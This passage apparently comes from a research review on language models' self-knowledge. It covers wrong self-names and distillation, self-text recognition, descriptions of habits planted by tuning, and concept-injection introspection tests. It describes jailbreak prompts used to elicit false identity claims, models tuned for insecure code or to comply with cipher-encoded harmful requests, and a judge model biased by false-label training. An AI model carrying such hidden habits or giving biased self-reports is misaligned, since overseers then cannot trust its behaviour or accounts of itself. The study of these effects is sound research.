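| reality | under 9% | 31% |
| existence | under 9% | 27% |
| meaning | under 9% | 25% |

The paper takes these figures as evidence that tuning amplified a way of talking that the base model already had. This interpretation fits the figures for "experience" and "understanding", but the base rates for the other four words are too low to tell whether tuning amplified an existing pattern or created a new one. The comparison also changed the prompt format as well as the weights, because the base model wrote gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts.

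Like Maczan's study, these two did not check whether the models' statements were true. A model that describes the thoughts it had on its way to work is referring to itself, and so is a Qwen model that introduces itself as ChatGPT, though both statements are false. A model has to refer to itself to state what it knows about its training in the first person, but it could do so twice as often without knowing any more about its training.

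### Names and makers before and after tuning

Names are useful because a grader can check them. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for models that name the wrong company as their maker. They treated a wrong name as a possible trace of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Their method has four steps:

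1. For each model, write down the facts of its identity, such as its name, developer and country.
2. Combine questions about identity ("Which team or company developed you?") with jailbreak prompts, which use role-play and similar tricks to get a model to drop its trained behaviour.
3. Have another model, GPT-4o mini, check each answer for contradictions with the facts.
4. Keep the prompts that produced contradictions, rewrite them and try again.

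A loose score counts any contradiction, while a strict score counts only answers in which the model claims to be another known AI, such as Claude or GPT. A hard score also requires that the prompt contain no identity keywords that the model could repeat. Lee and colleagues used the strict score to compare base and post-trained models.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
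| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

All five base models claimed to be another company's AI far more often than their post-trained versions did. So before post-training, the models had already learned names of AI systems and could write in the first person as one of them, but they did not reliably use the right name. This counts against the view that the persona comes entirely from post-training.

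Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show a higher degree of distillation. The scores do not really support that, because a base model can pick up "I am ChatGPT" from web pages without anyone deliberately training it on ChatGPT's answers. Lee and colleagues give this explanation for Qwen2.5-7B, whose base version often called itself GPT. That base model could also hold a normal conversation in a chat template, unlike the Qwen3 base model that wrote gibberish, so its pretraining may have included instruction data.

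The prompts probably inflated the scores as well. One jailbroken Llama model produced the claim that OpenAI had developed it in 2046, which is plainly part of a story. DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained Chinese model, had a strict score of 0.25 but a hard score of only 0.07, so most of its false claims seem to have followed prompts that already contained identity keywords. A base model is probably even more likely to continue the role-play in its prompt. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their prompts were leading. In their hand check of the AI judge, people agreed with its strict verdicts in 91% to 100% of cases, but the check covered only answers from four post-trained models.

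A model with a low score may have given its real name, declined to answer, or called itself "an AI assistant". The tuned Qwen models scored near zero, which shows that something in tuning stopped them from claiming other names. The most likely cause is training on the name Qwen.

Tuning does not always remove wrong names. Qwen-Max-0919, a larger post-trained model from the same company, scored 0.25, and 32% of its false claims involved Claude. Some of its answers closely matched Claude's wording, including one that refused to play a role and then said Anthropic had made it. The Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT instead. Lee and colleagues infer that Qwen-Max absorbed a good deal from Claude's safety training. If so, the wrong name may have entered through post-training data, but they did not test a base version of Qwen-Max, which could have shown whether the false claims appeared before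 post-training.

Training a model on another model's answers does not always transfer the other model's name. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet its answers mostly named Microsoft as its developer, sometimes together with OpenAI. They infer that Phi-4's developers carefully selected the data about its identity.

### How often finished models give the wrong name

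A 2026 sweep of 190 models used plain questions such as "Who are you?" rather than jailbreaks, which show what a model can be pushed into saying. There was no system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer usually puts before a conversation). Each model answered eight questions in eight languages, five times each, for a total of 320 answers. An AI judge extracted the name from each answer, and any name other than the model family's official one counted as a mismatch.

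About 8% of all answers gave a wrong name. About 60% of the models did so at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. These figures are compatible because a rare error is likely to turn up somewhere in 320 attempts. If a model gives a wrong name with probability p each time, its chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)³²⁰

When p is 0.3%, this is already 62%, so the 60% figure mostly shows that models are slightly unreliable. The 8% average comes from fewer models that make the mistake often. If half the models are below 1%, the other half must average roughly 15%.

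Most wrong answers were ChatGPT or Claude. When OLMo's post-trained models gave a wrong name, it was nearly always ChatGPT. When Kimi K2 and K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a wrong name, it was Claude in about 95% to 100% of cases. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but used more than a dozen names, with no single name making up half. A consistent wrong name suggests that the model learned that name for the role of assistant, while scattered names suggest that it learned no name and guesses each time.

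Error rates also varied by language and were lowest for questions in English and highest for those in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Qwen2.5 models made no errors in Chinese but many in Korean, Russian and Spanish. If a model had learned its name as one fact that it could use in every language, its error rates should have been more even. The uneven rates look more like the result of training on example answers in some languages but not others.

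Another part of the sweep used leading questions ("Are you Qwen?") and included three invented names as a control for models that tend to say yes. Among the real names, models accepted Qwen most often, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Llama or Mistral, although both are well-known model families, so familiarity with a name from training text can't be the only reason a model accepts it as its own.

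The sweep included no comparison with base models, so it cannot show which training stage introduced a name. It also reached most of the models through companies that host them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through one host than through the others, so the software around a model can affect the result.

### Facts that developers write into the tuning data

Some developers publish the answers they want a model to give about its identity. The Marin Community, an open model project, has a public set of short dialogues about the identity of a model called Marin's Latest MoE. In one dialogue, a user says the model is Google's Gemini, and the assistant replies that it is Marin's Latest MoE, trained by the Marin Community, and not Gemini. In many others, the user asks in casual or formal wording who trained, developed or maintains the model. Some dialogues include a mistaken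 belief for the assistant to correct.

These entries show that at least one developer deliberately prepares such facts. Many entries give the same reply, "I was trained by the Marin Community," so it is hard to treat a correct answer to "Who trained you?" as a sign that a model worked out its own origin. Finding out how well the model learns these facts would require testing it before and after training on the dialogues.

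The dialogues also contain facts about the model's training besides who made it. In several, the assistant says that its training data include material derived from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, three families of models with public weights, and that this does not change its identity. This is training self-knowledge in the full sense, since almost no one could guess it from general knowledge. The developer supplied it in a sentence the model could repeat.

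Other entries teach the model to say it does not know. When asked whether it uses a transformer architecture, the assistant answers, "That information is not known, so I should not guess," and it gives the same reply about its release date. But nearly all current language models are transformers, and the "MoE" in the model's name stands for mixture of experts, a design normally built from transformers. A model with modern pretraining could give a well-founded answer about its architecture, but the tuning data train it not to. So a post-trained model that denies knowing something about its training may have learned the denial, and its base version might do better on the same question. A comparison that assumes tuning can only add or reveal knowledge would miss this.

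There is little direct evidence on dates. In an experiment from July 2026, researchers told seven models that they were another model, for example with the line "You are Claude". Most accepted the new name and changed their claimed knowledge cutoffs (the dates after which they should have no information) to match. This sometimes contradicted other things they said about themselves.

The result fits the mixed view. A model's tuning data are unlikely to teach it to give a competitor's cutoff as its own. The model probably learned the date from other text, and the name was enough to prompt it. But a model told to be Claude may just be role-playing, as it would if told to be Napoleon. The experiment also used only post-trained models, so it doesn't show whether a base model would also match names to dates.

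### Kimi K3 and the name Claude

The best-known recent case of a model giving the wrong name is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026. On July 17, the researchers who ran the July experiment asked it ten times who it was, with no system prompt. Six answers were Kimi and four were Claude. When they repeated the question on July 20, all ten answers were Kimi, and they found no claims to be Claude in 40 answers across four conditions. They suspect that Moonshot changed something on its servers.

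With only ten runs, the 95% interval around four in ten is about 17% to 69%. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a larger analysis. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, he found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a substantial share of answers. The result depended heavily on wording, and most of the claims came from a single phrasing of the question.

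The US government treats the case as part of a larger pattern of copying. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic had already claimed in February that Moonshot used fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. On this reading, K3 learned the name from Claude's answers in its training data.

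Moonshot denies distilling Claude. Huang Zhenxin, the company's head of business, said on July 21 that K3's improvement came from original work on its architecture and training, according to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to a lack of evidence for the accusation. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* attributes many of the model's gains to its size, 2.8 trillion parameters, but says distillation from Claude clearly played a part. These disputes are mostly about where K3's abilities came from. The name it gives itself could have come from Claude even if its abilities did not, or the reverse.

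The name Claude may simply have come from the web. By 2026 pretraining corpora contained large amounts of text by and about Claude, and a model that learns to play an assistant needs a name. Many earlier models called themselves ChatGPT, but developers know about that mistake and may train against it. In K3's hidden reasoning, Greenblatt found three times as many mentions of OpenAI as of Anthropic as a maker to avoid claiming. Training a model to avoid the most common wrong name could leave the next most common one in its place.

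When Greenblatt wrote the beginning of K3's reply for it, K3 completed the reply with identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which programmers use to request a particular version of Claude. It is unclear where K3 learned to do this. Claude models do not describe themselves this way, so a model that had learned only from Claude's answers would be unlikely to produce these identifiers. They may have come from public code, which contains many of them, or from records of requests to Claude, if Moonshot kept those records and trained on them.

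A more literal explanation appeared in September, when Anthropic accused Moonshot in a report of sending Kimi users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Anthropic said it had found nearly 300,000 such requests in one instance, mostly to its Opus model, and that it believed Moonshot then trained on the answers. Moonshot declined to comment. If Claude wrote some of the replies, then "I am Claude" was correct in those cases, and the service was mislabeled.

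Some evidence suggests that this does not explain most of K3's behaviour in the July experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 88% of its answers to one set of questions with phrases like "I want to be direct with you", while K3 did so in 11%. The comparison is limited because it used Sonnet rather than Opus and the questions were not about identity. Running K3's weights on a researcher's own computers would be a cleaner test, since nobody could redirect the request. Moonshot promised to publish the full weights on July 27.

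How much a wrong name should raise suspicion of distillation can be written as a ratio. Let D mean that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, and c that K3 calls itself Claude:

P(D | c) / P(not D | c) = [P(c | D) / P(c | not D)] × [P(D) / P(not D)]

The name is strong evidence only if the first ratio on the right is large. Text about Claude on the web and training a model not to call itself ChatGPT both raise P(c | not D), which weakens the evidence. The consistency of the earlier Kimi models strengthens it, since models that pick up names from the web might vary more. P(c | D) may not be very high, because a developer can replace "Claude" with its own model's name before training. For the same reason, a model that always gives its correct name may still have learned a lot from a competitor's model.

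A base checkpoint of K3 would help show which stage of training introduced the name "Claude". If the checkpoint already continued "I am" with "Claude" in conversations with an unnamed assistant, the name probably came from pretraining or mid-training. If K3 did so only after supervised fine-tuning, researchers could look for the name in the example answers.

### Testing the link between names and their sources

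There is good evidence that right names come from tuning data. A developer usually chooses a model's name after collecting its pretraining text, the strict scores of the Qwen models fell almost to zero after tuning, and Marin's dialogues contain the correct answers word for word. The idea that wrong names come from text about or by other models is less well supported.

A base model can still get its name right without any tuning, because developers reuse names. The corpus for Llama 3.1 probably included many articles about Meta's earlier Llama models, so its base model could correctly complete "I am" with "Llama, a model from Meta". The strict score would not record this answer because it counts only false claims. A maker's name is easier to get right this way than a version number, so researchers should score the two separately.

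Some wrong names have no source at all. Lee and colleagues saw models refer to a "PersonGPT" during jailbreaks, and when they asked several models who had developed it, Llama, Gemini and GPT models made up an answer. A wrong name can also come from either pretraining or post-training. The Qwen2.5 base models claimed to be other AIs, as did Qwen-Max and the post-trained OLMo models. The OLMo models consistently named ChatGPT, and because their training data are public, researchers should be able to trace that answer. They could count the dialogues in the pretraining and tuning data that name ChatGPT, remove them from one stage at a time, and retrain.

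Similar experiments could show that the whole inference is wrong:

| Experiment | Result that would support the inference | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tune a base model on data with every mention of its name and maker removed | It stops giving the right name, or never starts | It gives the right name as often as before |
| Tune the same base model to use an invented name | It gives the invented name, at least in the languages of the tuning data | It keeps giving its developer's real name |
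| Tune a model with a pre-ChatGPT corpus on dialogues that name no AI system | It gives human or made-up names | It calls itself ChatGPT, although the name appears nowhere in its data |
| Ask a base model for a name that its developer chose after the corpus closed | It does no better than with made-up names | It picks the right name well above chance |

The result in the last row would most likely mean that the corpus contained more recent text than its developer thought, so researchers would have to search the corpus before drawing any other conclusion.

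Names are also a poor guide to facts that the tuning data leave out. To test where such facts come from, researchers could tune a base model to call itself by the name of an older, well-documented model, without giving it any other facts, and then ask when and how its developer trained it. If it accurately described the older model's training, its answers would be false about itself, but they would show that the facts came from pretraining and that a few tuning examples had led the model to apply them to itself.

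## Recognising its own writing and describing its trained habits

Tuning may make a model wordier, more cheerful or more willing to recommend a gamble, even if nothing in its training data describes the change. A model that could report such a change would have knowledge of its training that it had not read anywhere. Researchers have tested for this by asking models to recognise text they wrote and to describe habits they acquired in tuning. The best-known recognition experiment includes a base model, but the experiments on habits all start from post-trained models, which limits what they can show about where the ability comes from.

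### Llama3-8b and its base model

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, asked whether a small chat model from Meta and its base version could pick out their own writing. The models first wrote counterparts to human texts from four datasets:

- CNN: three or four short highlights of a news article
- XSUM: a one-sentence summary of a BBC article
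- Dolly: a summary of a Wikipedia passage, or an answer to a request for information in it
- Continuations: the next part of a text from Reddit, the EU AI Act or a similar source

Dolly supplied 1,188 texts and each of the others 1,000. In the paired test, the model saw its own text beside someone else's, together with the source article and the writer's instructions, and had to choose the one it wrote. Each pair appeared twice, with the order swapped. In the single-text test, the model saw one text and had to say whether it was the author. The score did not depend on the answer itself. A comparison counted as correct if

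P("Yes" | own text) > P("Yes" | other text)

so a model that said yes to everything could still do well if it was slightly surer about its own texts. The table gives the single-text results against human writers, where chance is 50%.

| Dataset | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Dolly | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model beat chance on every dataset except Dolly, but it got at least a third of the comparisons wrong. The base model never beat chance. An interim report on the same project, *Investigating the Ability of LLMs to Recognize Their Own*, gave the chat model higher scores on single texts, from 58% to 83%. On paired texts, the chat model scored about 66% to 73% in that report, and the base model again failed to beat chance.

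### Length, predictability and the style of chatbots

Some of the chat model's early success came from using length as a cue. Its CNN highlights were typically one and a half times as long as the human ones, and it tended to pick the longer text as its own. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore trimmed all the texts to the same length. The chat model could still tell its writing from people's, though mostly less accurately. It improved on Dolly, where the human answers had been longer than its own and picking the longer text had led it to wrong answers.

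Trimming the texts to control for length also removed most of the model's ability to tell its own text from that of other chat models, so what remained was mainly an ability to recognise how chatbots write. The model could do this without knowing anything about its own style, by recognising that a text reads like AI writing and knowing that it is an AI itself.

The interim report tested whether such general knowledge is enough. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same pairs and asked which text an AI had written. Sonnet beat chance on all four datasets. It did better than Llama on the continuations, about as well on the two news sets, and worse on Dolly. A model with no special connection to Llama could therefore do about as well as Llama.

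Ackerman and Panickssery also checked whether the chat model was relying on perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text's tokens a higher average log probability. A model's own text usually has low perplexity. In 99% of the continuation pairs, the chat model's text had lower perplexity than the human one, so always choosing the text with lower perplexity would have been almost perfect. But the model's choices had almost no correlation with perplexity (between −0.04 and 0.06 against human writers). This counts against introspection as the explanation, because the model apparently didn't use a very good signal of authorship that was present in its own computations.

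### A direction for "I wrote this"

To see how the chat model reached its decisions, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs in which it had judged both texts correctly. They recorded its activations h in the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and calculated an average difference:

v = mean(h | own text) − mean(h | human text)

They then removed the parts of v that reflected only a preference for an answer such as "A" or "Yes", scaled the result to length 1, and intervened on the model in three ways.

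- Adding a multiple of v while the model answered (h′ = h + αv) made it claim every text, whoever the author was. Subtracting v made it deny every text. This worked best in layers 14 to 16, with α between 3 and 6.
- Removing v from the activations (h′ = h − (v · h)v) cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. It had no effect on unrelated questions, or on the base model.
- Adding v only to the words of the text under judgement, and leaving the answer alone, also changed the model's decision. It worked in the paired test too, where the answer is just "1" or "2".

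The chat model does seem to use v, but v represents more than a writing style. It appears to combine the signal "this is me" with the pleasant manner that post-training rewards. When v was added, the model claimed to be Optimus Prime, Tesla's humanoid robot, and when v was subtracted, it denied being LLaMA. The texts that activated v most were warm and encouraging, while those that activated it least were irritable or technical. Adding v at very high strengths made the model keep repeating "I am good".

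The base model's activations along v were also higher for model-written texts, but activations correlated with the answer only in the chat model, and weakly, at a little over 0.1. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies a representation of the style and tuning connects it to the "I". But it is weak evidence of hidden self-knowledge in the base model, since any competent language model can distinguish a cheerful text from an irritable one.

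### Does the chat model know its style from experience?

Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation is that the chat model became familiar with its own outputs during post-training. This is plausible because RLHF trains a model on its own answers. Their best evidence is how the two models used length. The chat model correctly treated longer texts as its own. On the news sets, the base model also responded to length, but it attributed longer texts to someone else, although its own were longer.

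One objection is that a base model has no single style to recognise. It imitates a journalist when it summarises a BBC article and a forum user when it continues a Reddit thread, and the better it does this, the less its text differs from a person's. The interim report addressed this by showing the base model texts by the chat model, which do have a consistent style, and asking which text an AI had written. The base model did little or no better than chance, which makes the objection less convincing. However, the test also changed the question from one about the model itself to one about AI in general.

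The base model may also have failed because it didn't understand the question format. It nearly always said that it had written the text. The scoring corrects for a constant "yes", but not for a failure to connect "you" with whatever produced the passage. The length result suggests that the base model answered the paired question systematically, so confusion probably doesn't fully explain its failure. A fairer test would first give the model solved examples about other authors, such as which of two letters a particular novelist wrote. If it still failed after learning the format, there would be much stronger evidence that the ability comes from post-training.

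The chat template also accounts for some of the difference. In the chat model, the link between v and the answer strengthens sharply around layers 14 to 16, but this pattern disappears when the prompt has no role labels. Sonnet's success also means that the chat model need not have learned its style from experience. Tuning may only have taught it that it is an AI assistant, and it could then use its general knowledge of how assistants write to recognise its own writing.

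The chat model's explanations of its judgements did not help decide between these possibilities. In the interim report, it gave much the same reasons for claiming one summary as its own as for rejecting another, though it had written neither.

### Why later studies disagree

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found almost no self-recognition in ten much larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model read 1,000 short texts and 1,000 longer ones, a tenth of them its own, and said whether it had written each. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The ten models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. When they had to name the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as random guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though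 only four of the ten models on the list were GPT or Claude models.

Their reasoning suggests that some of these failures had little to do with style. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" as the author on the grounds that OpenAI had not released it yet. It was reasoning from older text and did not recognise its own name. In another case, it leaned towards "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty was unwise. That looks like caution learned in tuning, which could hide an ability to recognise its own text.

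In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the conflict to differences in how researchers run the test. They evaluated up to 21 post-trained models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models generally scored higher when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone. Scores were also higher when the texts appeared in the user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier replies.

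Quality was the main confound, because models tended to claim text as their own when they thought it was good. St. Amand and colleagues compared models by Elo score, a rating calculated from people's votes between pairs of answers. In the paired test, the judging model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which it outranked the other author. Against a stronger author, its accuracy often fell below chance. How often a model recognised its own text also correlated closely with how often it judged that text to be the better one, with R² (the share of variation in one that the other explains) between 0.61 and 0.89.

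Quality did not fully explain the models' accuracy. At equal Elo scores, the fitted accuracy in the paired test was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly above it for 17. But the effect of quality casts further doubt on the idea that Llama recognised its own style, because the direction v was associated with positive, helpful language. The chat model may have claimed texts because they sounded like good answers from an assistant.

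*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model might also recognise its own writing by checking a text against what it had been about to write. If so, placing the texts in the model's own earlier replies should make recognition easier. St. Amand and colleagues found that it made recognition harder, so this kind of check probably contributed little to their results.

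They also trained models to recognise their own text, using about 100 examples from each dataset, and the skill carried over to other formats and mostly to other kinds of text. They then used false labels to train GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's text as its own. When it later acted as a judge, it ranked that model's answers 1.14 places higher on average. Tuning can therefore lead a model to claim another model's style as its own, much as it can lead it to give the wrong name for itself. These results don't show what a base model would do, because neither later study tested one.

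### Habits that nobody described to the model

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) tuned models on examples of a habit without describing it, and the models could then describe it when asked. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that was tuned on insecure code and says, "The code I write is insecure." Describing a habit in this way is a form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses something it learned in training that the prompt does not mention.

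Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used three of these tasks in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* to find out how small a change to a model is enough for it to describe its trained habits. They tuned one model to prefer risky bets, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to get the user to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. They then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" or had the model pick the secret word from a list of ten.

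They tuned the models with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights W and trains a small addition to them. In its smallest form, a layer with input x computes

h = Wx + α(a · x)b

where tuning sets only the two vectors a and b, and α is a constant. The addition always pushes the activations along the same direction b, by an amount that depends on the input. In another version, Bozoukov and colleagues left all the weights alone and added one fixed vector, which they had extracted from the effect of a tuned model's addition. The table shows how often the models described the habit correctly.

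| Change to the model | Risky bets | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large addition in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Smallest addition in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One fixed vector, no change to the weights | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |

With vectors from the wrong habit, the models gave the target answer to about 20% of the code questions and 10% of the risk questions, so the correct vectors made a large difference.

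A model could get these scores without examining itself. A vector that makes all risky options more attractive would lead a model to choose the gamble and also to answer "risk" when asked which it prefers. The vector would then cause both the habit and the description, and the description would not be a report of the habit. A good control would be to ask the tuned model what a typical investor prefers. If it also answers "risk" to that question, the answer it gave about itself is not specific to itself.

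*Strangers to Themselves* used controls of this kind on habits that models already had, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Across twelve models and nine tests, a model's description of its own behaviour had a correlation of only 0.04 with what it did. Showing the model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24. But its answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour better (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves did better still (0.35), so most of what the models knew was about AI assistants in general.

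Models can do better on narrower questions. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that models without such training also predicted their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021). Those tasks included guessing a particular word in the model's next answer. That word depends on computations the model may already be carrying out as it reads the prompt, unlike how often the model would give in to users across a whole subject.

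Models are much worse at describing their habits when the questions are open. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models hidden habits and then asked questions such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters described the habit less than 10% of the time. The researchers then trained a single LoRA adapter on many models with different known habits, so that each model described its own. On models it had not been trained with, the adapter raised the rate to 38% for the smallest size and 77% for the largest. This favours elicitation, since the information about those models' habits had to come from their altered weights. But the adapter needed a lot of training, so ordinary chat tuning evidently doesn't bring out this ability well.

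### Random first words

Naphade and colleagues designed an experiment in which general knowledge about AI could not help a model predict its own answers. They took 500 questions from Dolly and tuned Qwen3-8B to begin or continue its answers with randomly generated labels from a set of 50. They then asked the model, "What will my first word likely be?" The tuning included no questions of this kind, but the model got better at predicting its labels. They conclude that introspection can arise from ordinary fine-tuning, without training in self-prediction.

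Because the labels were random, the model could not have guessed them from its knowledge of chatbots. But tuning linked each Dolly question to a label, and a simpler explanation is that showing the question again in the test could have triggered the same link. The researchers also restricted the output to the 50 labels, so the model might have given the same label even if the test had asked for another model's first word, or for something unrelated such as the name of a fish.

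A better version would teach the model one label for the first word and a different label for the second, then check whether it gives the right label for each question. It would also ask about another model as a control. If the answers changed correctly with the wording, a simple link between question and label would no longer explain them.

### Reporting an effect without remembering the training

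Suppose that training on data D changes a model's weights from θ₀ to θ₁. The model reports an effect of training if its description of itself matches how θ₁ behaves. It remembers the training if its description of the training matches details of D that its behaviour does not reveal, such as whether it learned to gamble from example answers or from rewards. A model could report an effect without remembering the training, just as a person can know that they are afraid of dogs without remembering the dog that bit them.

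In their experiment with a fixed vector, Bozoukov and colleagues told the model in one question that they had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way. With the vector added, a model whose weights nobody had tuned for gambling could answer "risky". That answer would correctly describe the model's current behaviour, but it could not be a memory of the training, because the model had never been trained that way.

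Shenoy and colleagues found a similar gap in models tuned to answer harmful requests written in cipher. With the adapter, seven of nine models revealed at least once that they complied with harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher in their training data. The cipher's name appeared only in user messages, which tuning had not taught the models to write.

Training a model on descriptions of itself can make those descriptions out of date. *Strangers to Themselves* tuned models on records of their own behaviour, which improved some of their predictions but also changed the behaviour. The tuned models then partly described their earlier behaviour, because they had learned the contents of the old records. In *Looking Inward*, by contrast, when the researchers changed the models' behaviour, the models' predictions changed too, as one would expect if the predictions depended on the current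 weights.

These experiments give little support to the view that prediction alone produces self-knowledge, but they don't test it fairly, because a base model cannot know about a habit it acquires only in later tuning. The results do count against the idea that developers must write every self-description into the tuning data, since nobody told the models that they took risks. The mixed view fits best. On this view, pretraining supplies concepts such as risk and insecure code, tuning creates the habit, and the assistant persona provides a self to attribute the habit to.

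The missing experiment is to give a base model the habit by tuning it on risky choices in plain text, with no assistant dialogues, and then ask about its preferences in ways that suit a base model. If it answered correctly, and its answers to the control question about other people did not change, this would show that a model can describe its habits without a persona from chat tuning. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that this ability may share mechanisms with the detection of planted concepts. However, supervised fine-tuning is enough to produce the descriptions but does not produce the detection.

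A model that can report its habits could also infer some facts about its training. If it can report that it refuses certain requests, and has learned from pretraining that developers use human ratings, it can infer that raters probably gave low ratings to answers to such requests.

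## Detecting a change in its own activations, stage by stage

Researchers can alter a model's activations while it reads a prompt, for example to plant a thought about bread, and then ask whether it notices anything unusual. This tests the model's access to its internal states, not its knowledge of facts about its training, such as its corpus, its maker or its training stages. The experiments are still relevant here because researchers have run them on checkpoints from every stage of training, so they can see when the ability appears.

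### How concept injection works

The usual method is concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It has five steps:

1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. The result is a vector v that stands for bread.
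2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength.
4. On control trials, ask the same question without adding anything.
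5. Have another AI model judge the answers.

Naming the concept proves little by itself, since a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question is. A "yes" is more informative because the vector has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model said it had noticed something before it named the right word.

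Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. In one failed trial, with the vector for "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Injecting concepts did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Random vectors worked much less well, and even when they were made larger, the model noticed only 9 out of 100.

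Lindsey also requires that a self-description depend causally on the state it describes. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because developers trained it to say so does not meet this condition. Concept injection is designed to test for this dependence by changing the state and checking whether the description changes.

Lindsey ran the same test on some base models. They often claimed to detect a thought on control trials, and none had a net score (correct identifications minus false positives) above zero. Results also varied with post-training among models that shared a base. Some unreleased versions of Claude models that Anthropic post-trained to avoid refusals gave many false positives, while others did better than the released versions.

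### Subtracting false positives

Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, using 500 concepts and Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. The table shows how often the base and post-trained versions claimed to detect a thought.

| Model | Injected trials | Control trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, strengths up to 4 | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% | −2.8 to −0.6 points |
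| Post-trained, strength 2 | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 points |
| Post-trained, strength 4 | 38.2% | 0% | +38.2 points |

At strength 2, the post-trained model detected injections better than the base model after subtracting false positives, even though the base model's raw detection rate was nearly four times as high. The base model said yes about equally often whether or not a concept had been injected, so its answers carried no information about the injection. Since the prompt states that half of the trials contain an injection, the base model may have been predicting how such a conversation would go.

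The difference between the two rates also depends on how much evidence a model needs before it answers yes. Suppose that injection raises the model's internal evidence for "yes" by one standard deviation. If the model answers yes whenever the evidence is above the midpoint between the control and injected averages, it will do so on 69% of injected trials and 31% of controls, a difference of 38 points. If its threshold is so high that it answers yes on only 1% of controls, it will answer yes on about 9% of injected trials, a difference of only 8 points, although the internal signal is the same. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, therefore separates sensitivity (how well the evidence distinguishes the two cases) from the criterion (how much evidence is needed for a yes).

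Caution cannot explain the base model's result. With the signal in this example and a false-positive rate of 42.3%, it would have answered yes on about 79% of injected trials, but it did so on about 40%. Either it had no useful signal or its answer did not depend on the signal.

### Which training stage makes the difference

OLMo-3.1-32B is an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, so Macar and colleagues could follow the ability through training. The base model had a high false-positive rate. So did the SFT checkpoint, whose detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false-positive rate. The DPO checkpoint was the first to discriminate correctly, with a detection rate 9.8 points above a false-positive rate close to zero. It still named the right concept on only 3.5% of injected trials.

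The negative score after SFT means the model said "yes" less often when there was something to detect than when there wasn't. One possible reason is that injection sometimes made the answer incoherent, and the judge was told to count incoherent answers as "no".

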